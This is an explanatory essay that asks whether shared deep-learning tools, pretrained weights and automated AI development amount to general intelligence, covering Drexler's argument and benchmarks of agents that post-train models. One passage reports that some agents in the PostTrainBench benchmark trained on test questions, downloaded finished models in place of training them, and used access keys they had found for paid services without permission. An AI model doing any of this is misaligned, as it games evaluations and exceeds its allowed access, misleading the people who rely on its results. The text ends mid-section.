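# Does Reusable Deep-Learning Infrastructure Amount to General Intelligence?

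## What is deep-learning infrastructure, and which parts of it can be reused?

Deep-learning infrastructure is the software, training methods, data pipelines, hardware and pretrained networks that engineers use to build AI systems. Engineers now use largely the same infrastructure to build systems that translate, read medical scans, write programs, play games and steer robots, which raises the question of whether it is already a general intelligence, or most of one. It can learn almost any task for which someone supplies enough examples and a way to score the results, which resembles what people mean by general intelligence. But each resulting system may do only one job, and two such systems may have nothing in common except the tools that made them, as a violin and a dining table can come from the same workshop. The answer therefore depends largely on which parts of the infrastructure two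 systems share.

### Training a network

A neural network performs arithmetic on its input in a series of layers. For a chest X-ray, the input is the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero. The next layer does the same to those results with its own weights, and so on. A "deep" network has many layers. The final output is a number, such as 0.3, which a doctor can read as a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is useless.

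Training needs examples with known answers and a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the patient did have pneumonia, an output of 0.3 costs about 1.20 and an output of 0.9 only about 0.11. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and a second procedure, gradient descent, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

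new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training then makes another small adjustment using the next few examples, and repeats this over very many steps for large networks.

The procedure has become routine. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* gives app developers instructions for specialising the language model on Apple devices. Its sample command trains on four examples at a time, goes through the whole set five times and sets the learning rate to 0.001. The developer holds back some examples to check for overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training answers and does badly on new cases.

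The update rule is not specific to lungs, so an engineer can keep it when the data and the form of the input and output change. To train a translator, the engineer turns text into numbers and has the network assign a probability to each possible next word. The loss can also stay the same. For chess, the input is a position and the right answer might be the move that a strong player chose.

### From shared code to shared weights

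*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) describes AI systems as growing more alike over time. Machine learning let many tasks share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share an architecture (the layout of the layers), and foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, let them share the model itself.

In the most limited form of reuse, two systems share code and a training method but need not share any learned parameters. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) describes the recipe as now heavily standardised: a transformer (an architecture that lets each part of the input draw on the other parts), backpropagation, and a form of gradient descent, very often Adam. Robotics uses the same tools. For example, LeRobot, an open library for training robots, runs on PyTorch, a general deep-learning library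 also used for language models.

Hardware carries over to new tasks about as easily as code, because the chips multiply matrices whatever the matrices represent. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the largest public store of models, reports that most models are optimised for NVIDIA's processors. Researchers can also rent the hardware through services such as Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines launched in 2025. According to VentureBeat, the customer writes the measure of error and the training loop, and the company's machines do the computing.

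Data are harder to reuse, since chest X-rays don't help a network learn chess. Collections of general text are the main exception, and some developers release theirs for free. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, releases datasets along with its models and now has nearly two petabytes of storage on Hugging Face for them. Robotics could reuse existing code but needed new data. The number of robotics datasets on Hugging Face grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, by which time robotics was the largest category on the site. Training on text that another network generated can also transfer some of what that network learned, without copying its weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained its own model, Inkling, partly on text from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

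Copying a network's weights is a much bigger step than reusing its architecture or code, because the weights store what the network has learned. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) classifies a public model as derived if its makers trained, compressed or merged another model's weights, but not if they only used the same architecture or code.

The usual way to reuse weights has two stages. Pretraining trains a network on broad data, often on a task that is useful only as preparation, such as predicting the next word of a text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the intended task. The practice is older than today's language models. *Computer Audition* (2024) describes the wave of systems that adapted weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to other tasks.

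Thinking Machines released Inkling, a base model made for this purpose, in July 2026. It has 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time, and IBM notes that its licence lets anyone download, run and fine-tune it. In a passage Willison quotes, Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model available and recommends it as a base for customisation. The Decoder reports that Tinker customers can swap one base model for another by changing a single string in the code, which shows that the training code is easy to separate from the weights it trains.

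The most popular base is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent by February 2026. Counts of the total number of Qwen derivatives vary. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448. Alibaba's own figure is over 300,000 (Fortune, 2026).

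*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of public models. One example, IBM's Granite 3.1, has 146 descendants over five generations. Only five of its eighteen direct descendants are fine-tunes. The other thirteen are quantizations, which are copies with the weights rounded off to save memory, so the number of descendants doesn't measure how many new skills were added.

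### Adapters and instructions

Full fine-tuning leaves the engineer with a complete second copy of the weights for each task. An adapter is a small add-on that avoids this. The engineer freezes the base and trains only a few extra matrices, most often by the method of low-rank adaptation that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Suppose that one layer of the base multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds a correction made of two thin matrices, B (d rows and r columns) and A (r rows and k columns), so that the output h becomes

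h = Wx + BAx

W never changes. If d and k are both 4,096 and the rank r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million weights and the two thin matrices together hold 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports cutting the number of weights to train by a factor of up to 10,000.

In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) took a census of 7,051 public adapters for seven base models in November 2026 and found a median rank of 16. The median file for a base of 8 billion weights was 160 MiB, roughly a hundredth of the size of the base itself at two bytes per weight. One machine can therefore hold a single copy of W and add whichever correction a request needs. Of the 62 serving systems in Kliukovkin's survey, only three choose the correction themselves. Almost all the others assume that the request includes the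 name of its adapter.

The resulting skill depends on both the base model and the adapter. An adapter for Apple's on-device model works only with the model version it was trained on, so developers had to train a new adapter for each new version. According to a June 2026 reply in the *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread on Apple's developer forum, support for adapters ends with version 27 of the operating systems.

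Sharing goes furthest when the weights stay unchanged and the user steers the model with written instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples. *Computer Audition* calls this a dramatic departure from the older practice of changing weights for each task. Apple advised developers to try instructions and calls to outside tools first, and to train an adapter only if those fall short. A flaw in shared weights can affect any task that uses them. Bommasani and colleagues warned that models adapted from a foundation model, such as by fine-tuning, also inherit its defects.

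### The toolkit, the collection and the single model

Three hypothetical systems illustrate these differences. Each must translate Portuguese into English, read chest X-rays and play chess.

The toolkit trains a separate network for each task, starting from random weights. Its owner puts in pairs of sentences and gets a translator, then puts in labelled X-rays and gets a second network that can only read X-rays. The collection consists of trained networks and a dispatcher, a program that passes each request to the right network. The single model is one network trained on all three tasks, and the user specifies which one it should do.

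| What the three tasks share | Toolkit | Collection | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, training method, hardware | Yes | Often, but the networks could come from three different makers | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Yes, one pool |
| Weights | None | None | One set for all three |
| Entrance for the user | No, three separate programs | Yes, the dispatcher | Yes, the model itself |
| Effect of more X-ray training | X-ray network only | X-ray network only | Possibly all three tasks |

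The collection and the single model can look identical to a user, who could type a sentence, upload a scan and get two good answers from either. But retraining the translator in the collection leaves the chess network unchanged, while the same training in the single model could make it better or worse at chess.

Some real systems don't fit neatly into the table's categories, for two reasons. First, a collection can consist of three adapters on one frozen base, so the tasks share what the base learned in pretraining but not what each adapter learns. Second, a single model may use only some of its weights for each task. Inkling routes each input to the parts of the network that suit it best, so translation and chess could in principle use largely different weights in the same model. Only experiments can show how much the weights used for different tasks overlap in trained networks.

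### Method, product and organisation

People who call deep learning "general" may mean the method, the product or the organisation that uses them, and showing that one of these is general does not show that the others are.

A method is general if the same procedure works for many kinds of task. Gradient descent meets this standard very well, both in the toolkit and in the single model, provided somebody has supplied the data and the measure of error.

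A product is general if one trained system, as it stands, can do many tasks. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission describes as usable for a variety of tasks and in many systems. The Commission's guidelines treat the amount of computation used in training as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. But PPC Land quotes their example of a model that passes the threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate text, yet is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech competently. In that example, a general method and a lot of computation produce a narrow product. The toolkit would likewise produce three narrow products.

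An organisation is general if its people, tools and trained systems can together take on a new task. A company that owns the toolkit may well meet this definition. If it is asked to read handwriting, its engineers will collect samples and train a fourth network. But a company of able people with no neural networks might meet it too, so we can learn little about the machinery from the result unless we know how much of the work the people did. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) claims that general intelligence can belong to a whole body of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. That claim holds only if the human share of the work becomes small.

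## Why might shared learning machinery count as general intelligence?

The most developed argument that shared learning machinery counts as general intelligence comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology. In his 2019 report, he suggested looking at how engineers make AI systems, at a time when most discussion of advanced AI assumed a single artificial agent that would learn, plan and act much as a person does. Engineers' research and development produces AI services, systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources. Making a new service is itself a task that a service could in principle do, so he concludes that the services together could be generally intelligent.

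He never numbers his premises, and they lie scattered over several chapters, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. "Intelligence" can mean the capacity to learn or the competence to do things, and a system can have one without the other.
2. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.
3. A process that builds a separate system with a new capability has developed that capability, even if the process itself stays the same.
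4. AI development, once automated, can produce a system for any new task.
5. Automated AI development, together with its products, is therefore generally intelligent, even if no single system in it is.

Drexler (2019) summarized this in a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, as "Automated service development is general intelligence". The claim depends heavily on the word "automated".

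### Learning capacity and competence

People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she can't yet do very much, but they call a senior physicist intelligent because of what she can do and rarely ask how fast she still learns. Drexler separates learning from ability with a thought experiment in which a drug or a neurological defect stops a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories. She could still solve a hard problem in an afternoon, and we would still call her intelligent, even though she would forget the problem by the next day. A similar real case is Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later, he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average.

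Competence is rarely separated from learning in people, but AI engineers separate the two routinely. They train a network, freeze its weights and release it, and every copy then does its job without learning further. In reinforcement learning, engineers use rewards for good results to adjust the weights during training, and the finished system works without the rewards.

Drexler draws further contrasts between human and machine learning. A person normally learns while doing. Her experience is her own and comes one event at a time, she can't choose not to learn from it, and she can pass on what she knows only by teaching. Engineers can pool the experience of many AI systems, decide whether to train on it, and download the result to another machine.

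His example is self-driving cars. If N cars share their data, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and the cost of training is split N ways. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with the necessary hardware. If each drove for one hour a day, together they would collect more than eleven years of continuous driving every day. If engineers fixed each new kind of error as soon as one car made it, any particular car would have at most a 1/N chance of being the one that made it.

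The learner in this arrangement is the whole process of collecting data, training and testing, and the individual cars are its products. So if anything here is intelligent in the way a child is, it is the process.

The example of the forgetful scientist doesn't establish that shared learning machinery is generally intelligent, because she is competent but can't learn. The toolkit can produce a translator, an X-ray reader and a chess player, but it can't do any of their work before training. The child is a closer comparison, but still not a very close one. A child who learns chess can then play it, whereas the toolkit's training code only adjusts the network that plays. Drexler therefore needs another reason to attribute the trained networks' skills to the process that produces them.

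### Building a skill into something else

Drexler argues that general intelligence is the same thing as a general ability to develop new capabilities. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and Drexler notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is similar. Both older definitions concern what a system can already do. Drexler thinks they miss what we mean by human intelligence, and he has a point. Nobody can do every job, but people can learn many different ones. Most dentists, for example, could have become pilots.

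Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop capabilities. This implies that nothing is generally intelligent unless it can develop new capabilities, which is doubtful. If the forgetful scientist had mastered every subject before her injury, most people would call her generally intelligent even if she never learned anything again. But Drexler's conclusion requires only the converse, that anything with an open-ended ability to develop capabilities is generally intelligent, wherever those capabilities end up.

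When people gain a new capability, we care whether it is in them or in their tools. A woman who learns accounting changes herself, but if she writes an accounting program, she changes only her computer and may still be bad at accounting. Drexler thinks this distinction comes naturally to us because our brains are opaque, and that it is artificial for computers. Suppose a chatbot can't play chess. Its makers could train its weights further until it can, or train a separate chess network and have the chatbot pass positions to it. The user gets good moves either way, so Drexler counts both as developing a capability, and he sees no need for a generally intelligent system to modify itself.

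Drexler also compares AI services with the single agent that other writers expected. An agent that took up a new job would have to work out what the job requires, find a way to do it, test the result and respond to feedback. AI developers visibly go through the same steps. If an agent would count as generally intelligent for doing all of this inside one machine, it is hard to see why spreading the steps over many machines should matter. General intelligence could then belong to what Drexler calls a "pool of functionality". *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his views, describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature".

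This comparison is convincing if output is all that matters. But, as with the single model and the collection, training the chatbot's own weights might also change its other skills, whereas training a separate network would not. Anyone who thinks general intelligence requires shared understanding will therefore reject premise 3, however well the services perform.

### How services could cover every task

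Drexler takes organisations as his model, which already get results that no member could get alone. Specialisation works because many bodies of knowledge depend little on each other. One student can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management, and neither has to wait for the other. The separation is never complete, since both need arithmetic. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised domains.

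A pool of specialists needs some way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggests representing every task and every service as a list of numbers, called a vector, and training the system so that a task's vector lies close to those of the services that do it well. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between a request q and a service s:

similarity = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors. The answer is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a toy example, a request to read an X-ray of a hand has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). A service for chest X-rays at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.8, and a chess service at (0, 0, 1) scores 0. Real vectors have up to thousands of numbers, but searching them is fast. Drexler cites a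 method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor.

He imagines each service as a tile that covers a region of this space. The hand X-ray falls into a gap near the chest service's tile, so the system could fine-tune the chest network. If no service is close enough, a metalearning system, which has learned to train new networks quickly, could try to fill the gap. If that fails, an automated research system could search for a new architecture, training algorithm or dataset. Each fallback covers a wider range of tasks than the one before, but takes longer and uses more resources the first time.

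In a summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains why a collection of AI services would be general. Almost anything people do can count as a task, including creating a service. So when no existing service fits, the collection can make one by training a new system or combining existing ones.

The earlier collection of three networks and a dispatcher falls well short of this. If a user uploads a page of handwriting, the dispatcher has nowhere to send it. The toolkit could produce a handwriting network, but only if somebody runs it. Drexler's system combines the collection with the toolkit and adds something that notices when a network is missing and runs the toolkit without help. He expected most of the tiles to be specialised systems, but later acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that a single language model now covers many of them. That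 makes each tile larger but doesn't change the logic of the argument.

### One learning method for many domains

Two well-known results, one from neuroscience and one from board games, suggest that not every new task needs a new theory of learning. If every task did, Premise 4 would be hard to believe.

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rewired the brains of newborn ferrets. They removed some of the brain areas where nerve fibres from the eye normally end, and cut off the usual input to the brain's relay station for sound. Fibres from the eye then grew into that relay station, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. When the ferrets grew up, many cells in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

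Sur's group later tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. They rewired only one side of the brain and, using the normal side, trained the animals to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When they then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The ferrets could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

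The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had already proposed in 1978 that all parts of the cortex carry out the same basic operation. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, later popularised the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, according to which much of human intelligence may come from one learning procedure applied to different inputs. The ferret experiments partly support this hypothesis, because they show that the input does much to determine what a patch of cortex learns. But sight and hearing are both senses, so the experiments are little evidence about law or chess, and the ferrets' poorer vision suggests that the auditory cortex was not a blank slate. The experiments also concern how the animal learns rather than what it has learned, and in that respect the ferret's cortex resembles the toolkit.

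AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Google's laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, resembles it even more closely. Given only the rules of a game and a network with random weights, it played against itself. For each position the network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. A search procedure used these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

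loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave it, and π(a) is its probability after the search had looked ahead. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large. The network thus learned to predict the search's results without searching, which made the next search better.

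DeepMind used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, with almost the same settings for chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6, and drew the rest. It overtook the best shogi program in two hours.

AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, shogi and Go, which had each occupied specialists for decades. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. People also wrote the rules into the program and decided how to represent each board as numbers. In all three games, both players see the whole board, the winner is clear, and a computer can play tens of millions of practice games. Most jobs have none of these features. AlphaZero is good evidence that a learning method can carry over between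 tasks of one broad kind, but Drexler's argument requires a process that works for all kinds.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that any such process could exist. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it has not seen.

A small example shows why. Suppose each input is three binary digits, so there are eight possible inputs, and a rule labels each input 0 or 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A learner sees the correct labels for five inputs and must guess the other three. Eight of the 256 rules fit the five known labels, and for any unseen input, four of those eight give 1 and four give 0. So if all the rules are equally likely, every guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right. A sophisticated network does no better on average than a coin toss or a program that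 always guesses the opposite of what the network would.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) conclude that an intelligence able to do anything computable is not feasible. They also argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

The reply is that hardly any of the problems in Wolpert's average resemble problems that people have. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum et al., 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much pattern data contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have a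 complexity of about a million bits because a program can do little better than list them.

Strings that can't be shortened much vastly outnumber the rest. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. An average over all rules is therefore almost entirely an average over rules with no pattern to learn. Under a typical rule, changing one pixel of a chest X-ray would reverse the diagnosis half the time, which is not how real scans behave. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have built-in preferences that suit it. In theory, a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from any data of low complexity. No computer can apply that preference perfectly, since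 no program can find the shortest program for every string, but that does not rule out good approximations.

The same disagreement arises about people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier version of the argument that Goldfeder and colleagues make confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but almost everything anyone would ask of an AI system is one of those problems, is similar to one, or at least contains some pattern to find.

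So the theorem limits premise 4 but doesn't refute it. Automated development could at best produce a system for any task with a learnable pattern, and Drexler accepts that limits on time, information and resources rule out universal competence. He can't avoid the theorem by having the process choose a suitable algorithm for each task, because the chooser and its algorithms together form one larger learning algorithm, to which Wolpert's proof also applies. Choosing algorithms this way works only because new tasks tend to resemble old ones.

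Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists outperform generalists, so we should not use the same AI to fold proteins and laundry. This may be a problem for a single general model, but the toolkit avoids it by making specialists. They recommend building strong specialists, combining them where necessary, and judging AI by how fast it acquires new skills. Drexler could agree with nearly all of that. The main difference is that he would call the result general intelligence.

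### Does the argument prove too much?

If anything that can produce a performer for any new task is generally intelligent, then universities, programming languages and evolution would qualify along with AI development. A university can turn students into chemists or translators, and can open a department for a subject that did not exist ten years ago. A programming language can express any program that anyone could write. Evolution has produced wings, echolocation and the human brain. An argument that counts all of these as general intelligences either contains a mistake or uses the term so loosely that its conclusion about AI means little.

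| | What works out the new skill | Typical time | Can it take on a task by request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Its staff and students | Years | Yes |
| Programming language | The programmer | Depends on the programmer | No |
| Evolution | Mutation and natural selection | Many generations | No |
| Toolkit and its engineers | Engineers set up the problem, gradient descent finds the weights | Hours to months | Yes |
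| Fully automated AI development | Machines, at every step | Unknown, perhaps hours | Yes |

Drexler would probably accept that a university has general intelligence. He writes that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* notes that human-built spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything involved. But a university, like a company that owns a deep-learning toolkit, gets most of its general intelligence from its members.

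A programming language is easier to exclude, because it does none of the searching for the right program. For the same reason, being able in principle to compute anything can't be sufficient for general intelligence, since a laptop with unlimited memory could do that. Gradient descent does some of the searching. Once an engineer has supplied examples and a loss, it finds weights that no engineer could have written by hand. The toolkit therefore has a better claim to general intelligence than a language does, but a weaker one than a process that also supplied the examples and the loss.

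Evolution is the awkward case because it needs no human help. One possible reply is that it is too slow, since a complex new ability usually takes many generations to evolve. A better reply is that nobody can give it a task. As Drexler notes, evolution selects for reproductive success, whereas engineers judge a system by its fitness for a purpose. Some people may still call evolution a very slow general intelligence, but used that way, the label is little help in judging whether a system could take over a person's work next month.

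Breadth matters as well as automation and speed. Few people would call a fully automated version of AlphaZero generally intelligent, even if it could master any board game overnight. All three properties come in degrees, so we can't use the argument to identify a point at which AI development becomes a general intelligence, but we can use it to compare processes. If two processes cover the same range of tasks, one that needs an hour of an engineer's time for each new skill is closer to general intelligence than one that needs a year.

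The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, the claim that automated development could handle any new task. A critic can reject premise 3 on principle, but if premise 4 is false, the argument fails even for those who accept everything else. In 2019, premise 4 was a forecast. Programs could already search for better network layouts, training settings and variants of gradient descent, but people had to define the range of options. Drexler expected that defining both the options and the tasks themselves would depend on human insight for some time.

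The process may take longer for some tasks. In a discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train on, and the next technology may not resemble them. Dai said a general-purpose reasoner might manage it but could also replace many of the narrower services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how to build one and was relying on the broad trend of AI systems handling more and more complex tasks.

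Even ordinary tasks raise the same difficulty. Before the toolkit can learn to read handwriting on cheques, somebody has to notice that a bank needs this, collect samples that resemble real cheques, and decide how much worse it is to misread an amount than a signature. If engineers do this work, much of the general intelligence in the process is still theirs.

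## How much of the work of adding a new skill do people still do?

Engineers do a smaller share of the work in adding a new skill than they did in 2019, when Drexler wrote his report. AI agents can now do much of what an engineer used to do between receiving a task and handing over a trained network. These agents are language models that can write and run code, search the web and work on one project for hours or days. They are much better at some parts of the job than at others.

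### A speech recogniser for Wolof

Suppose a hospital in Dakar wants software that types up what patients say in Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal. The hospital must first choose the objective, which means deciding what counts as a good transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words actually spoken. To take an example in English, if a patient says "two tablets every night" and the software writes "ten tablets every night", the error rate is 25 per cent. Writing "each" for "every" would give the same error rate but do no harm, so the hospital may want to give more weight to mistakes in numbers and drug names. It also has to decide what to do with the French words that many people in Dakar mix into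 their Wolof. An agent can raise these questions and propose answers, but people who know how doctors use the notes still have to choose.

The next step is to gather data. An agent can search public collections for Wolof speech, check the licences and clean the files. If nobody has recorded medical conversations in Wolof, people have to do so. Patients must agree to be recorded, and Wolof speakers must transcribe the conversations.

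An agent can pick the base model with little help. Several laboratories have released networks pretrained on speech in many languages. Meta's XLS-R, for example, was pretrained on 436,000 hours of recordings in 128 languages. The agent can fine-tune a few such models on an hour of Wolof, compare their error rates and keep the best.

Training is also a job for an agent, because the method is standard. The network cuts the recording into slices of about a fiftieth of a second and assigns each slice a probability for every letter and for a "blank". Nobody has marked which slice contains which letter, so a common loss adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the right transcript over the slices:

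loss = −log Σ P(a)

Here a is any sequence of letters and blanks that becomes the right transcript when you merge repeated letters and then delete blanks. For the word "no" and three slices, there are five such sequences: n-n-o, n-o-o, blank-n-o, n-blank-o and n-o-blank. Researchers published this loss in 2006, and PyTorch includes it, so the agent only needs to write a short script around it.

People and agents share the work of diagnosing errors. Suppose the recogniser gets 12 per cent of words wrong on the agent's own test files but 40 per cent on the wards. The agent can sort the errors by speaker and background noise, guess at a cause and try a remedy, such as mixing ward noise into the training recordings. But if the cause is that the transcribers spelled the same drug in four ways, a Wolof speaker may have to point it out.

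The final test needs recordings that neither the network nor the agent has seen. A computer can calculate the error rate, but the hospital has to decide whether 12 per cent is good enough for medical records and is responsible for the mistakes.

The steps that stay with people can take up most of the schedule. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two critics of forecasts of explosive AI progress, makes this point about AI research with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

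overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that machines can speed up, and s is how many times faster they make it. If recording and transcribing take eight of the project's ten weeks, p is 0.2. If agents do everything else a hundred times faster, the project goes only 1.25 times faster, and the hospital still waits just over eight weeks.

### Forty settings and twelve thousand designs

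Engineers began to automate their own work long before they had agents. They started with hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. The simplest method, grid search, tries every combination from a list. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that random combinations usually work better, because often only one or two settings matter much. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Neural architecture search applied the same idea to the layout of the network. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others, and rewarded it according to how well each design worked after training. Their search used 800 graphics processors and tried 12,800 designs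 for one image-recognition benchmark. In 2020 another Google team's program, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, relates today's attempts at self-improving AI to this work. Agents can go further because they write their own code and can try options that nobody specified in advance.

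### Applying a known recipe

Researchers have measured how well agents handle the middle of the process, from finding data to finishing the training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small language model fresh from pretraining, one graphics processor and ten hours to make the model as good as possible at a particular test. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent gets no starter code or set strategy and can't ask a person for help. There are four base models and seven tests, including school maths, programming and health questions, so a full run produces 28 fine-tuned models. In effect, the agent uses the toolkit to make a separate model for each task.

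When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2 per cent on average. The official versions of the same models, which their makers had fine-tuned, scored 51.1. By November, a system described in *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0.

| Score, per cent | Calling outside tools | School maths | Open-ended chat | Weighted average, all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, before fine-tuning | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
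| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, working alone | 94.4 | 69.5 | 26.4 | 36.2 |
| *TrainExplorer*, using the model GLM-5.2 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 34.7 | 39.0 |
| Official versions | 85.0 | 87.0 | 70.2 | 51.1 |

By March, the best agent had closed 36 per cent of the gap between the base models' score of 7.5 and the official versions' score, and by November it was 72 per cent. The comparison is unfair to both sides. The agents could tune a model for a single test, while the official versions had to be good at everything at once, which helps to explain why the agents beat them at calling tools. But the companies had far more time and computing power than the agents, which were limited to ten hours and one processor.

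The higher score came partly from better use of what people had already published. *TrainExplorer* divides the work among several agents. One picks methods that might suit the task from a library of more than 300 research papers chosen by the researchers. Another proposes a single change to the data or the training, a third writes and runs the code, and a fourth compares the results before and after. Agents without such help tended to keep adjusting whatever method they had tried first. On the smallest base model, removing the planning stage that uses the library cut the score from 37.8 to 32.5.

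People also supplied the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), an agent starts with the base model, the target, a way to measure success and a limit on computing. In the Wolof example, the hospital would already have chosen its objective and prepared the final test. The agent would still have to find training data, but it couldn't record any patients.

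The hospital also can't simply trust the result. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Some found access keys to paid AI services and used them without permission to generate data. A recogniser trained on the test recordings would score very well on the test but do worse on the wards, so somebody has to check for this or build a test that the agent can't access.

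Even so, applying a known recipe takes people less and less time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly loose prompt. (Post-training covers fine-tuning and any other training after pretraining.) According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), neither model reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people who work with AI to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic, to make a fine-tuning script run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what took eight hours with Opus 4.6.

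### Inventing a recipe

Many engineers have fine-tuned models to do school maths and written about it. The agents have a much more mixed record on tasks that need a method nobody has published.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI tested whether agents could find a method as good as self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent human invention they had never seen. When a language model practises programming by reinforcement learning, it usually learns only whether each program passed. SDPO also uses the error messages. It shows the model its failed attempt together with the error message, works out which words this makes the model more likely to produce, and trains the model to prefer those words even without the message.

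Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each, without internet access, and told them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. It scored them by how much of SDPO's improvement they achieved:

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

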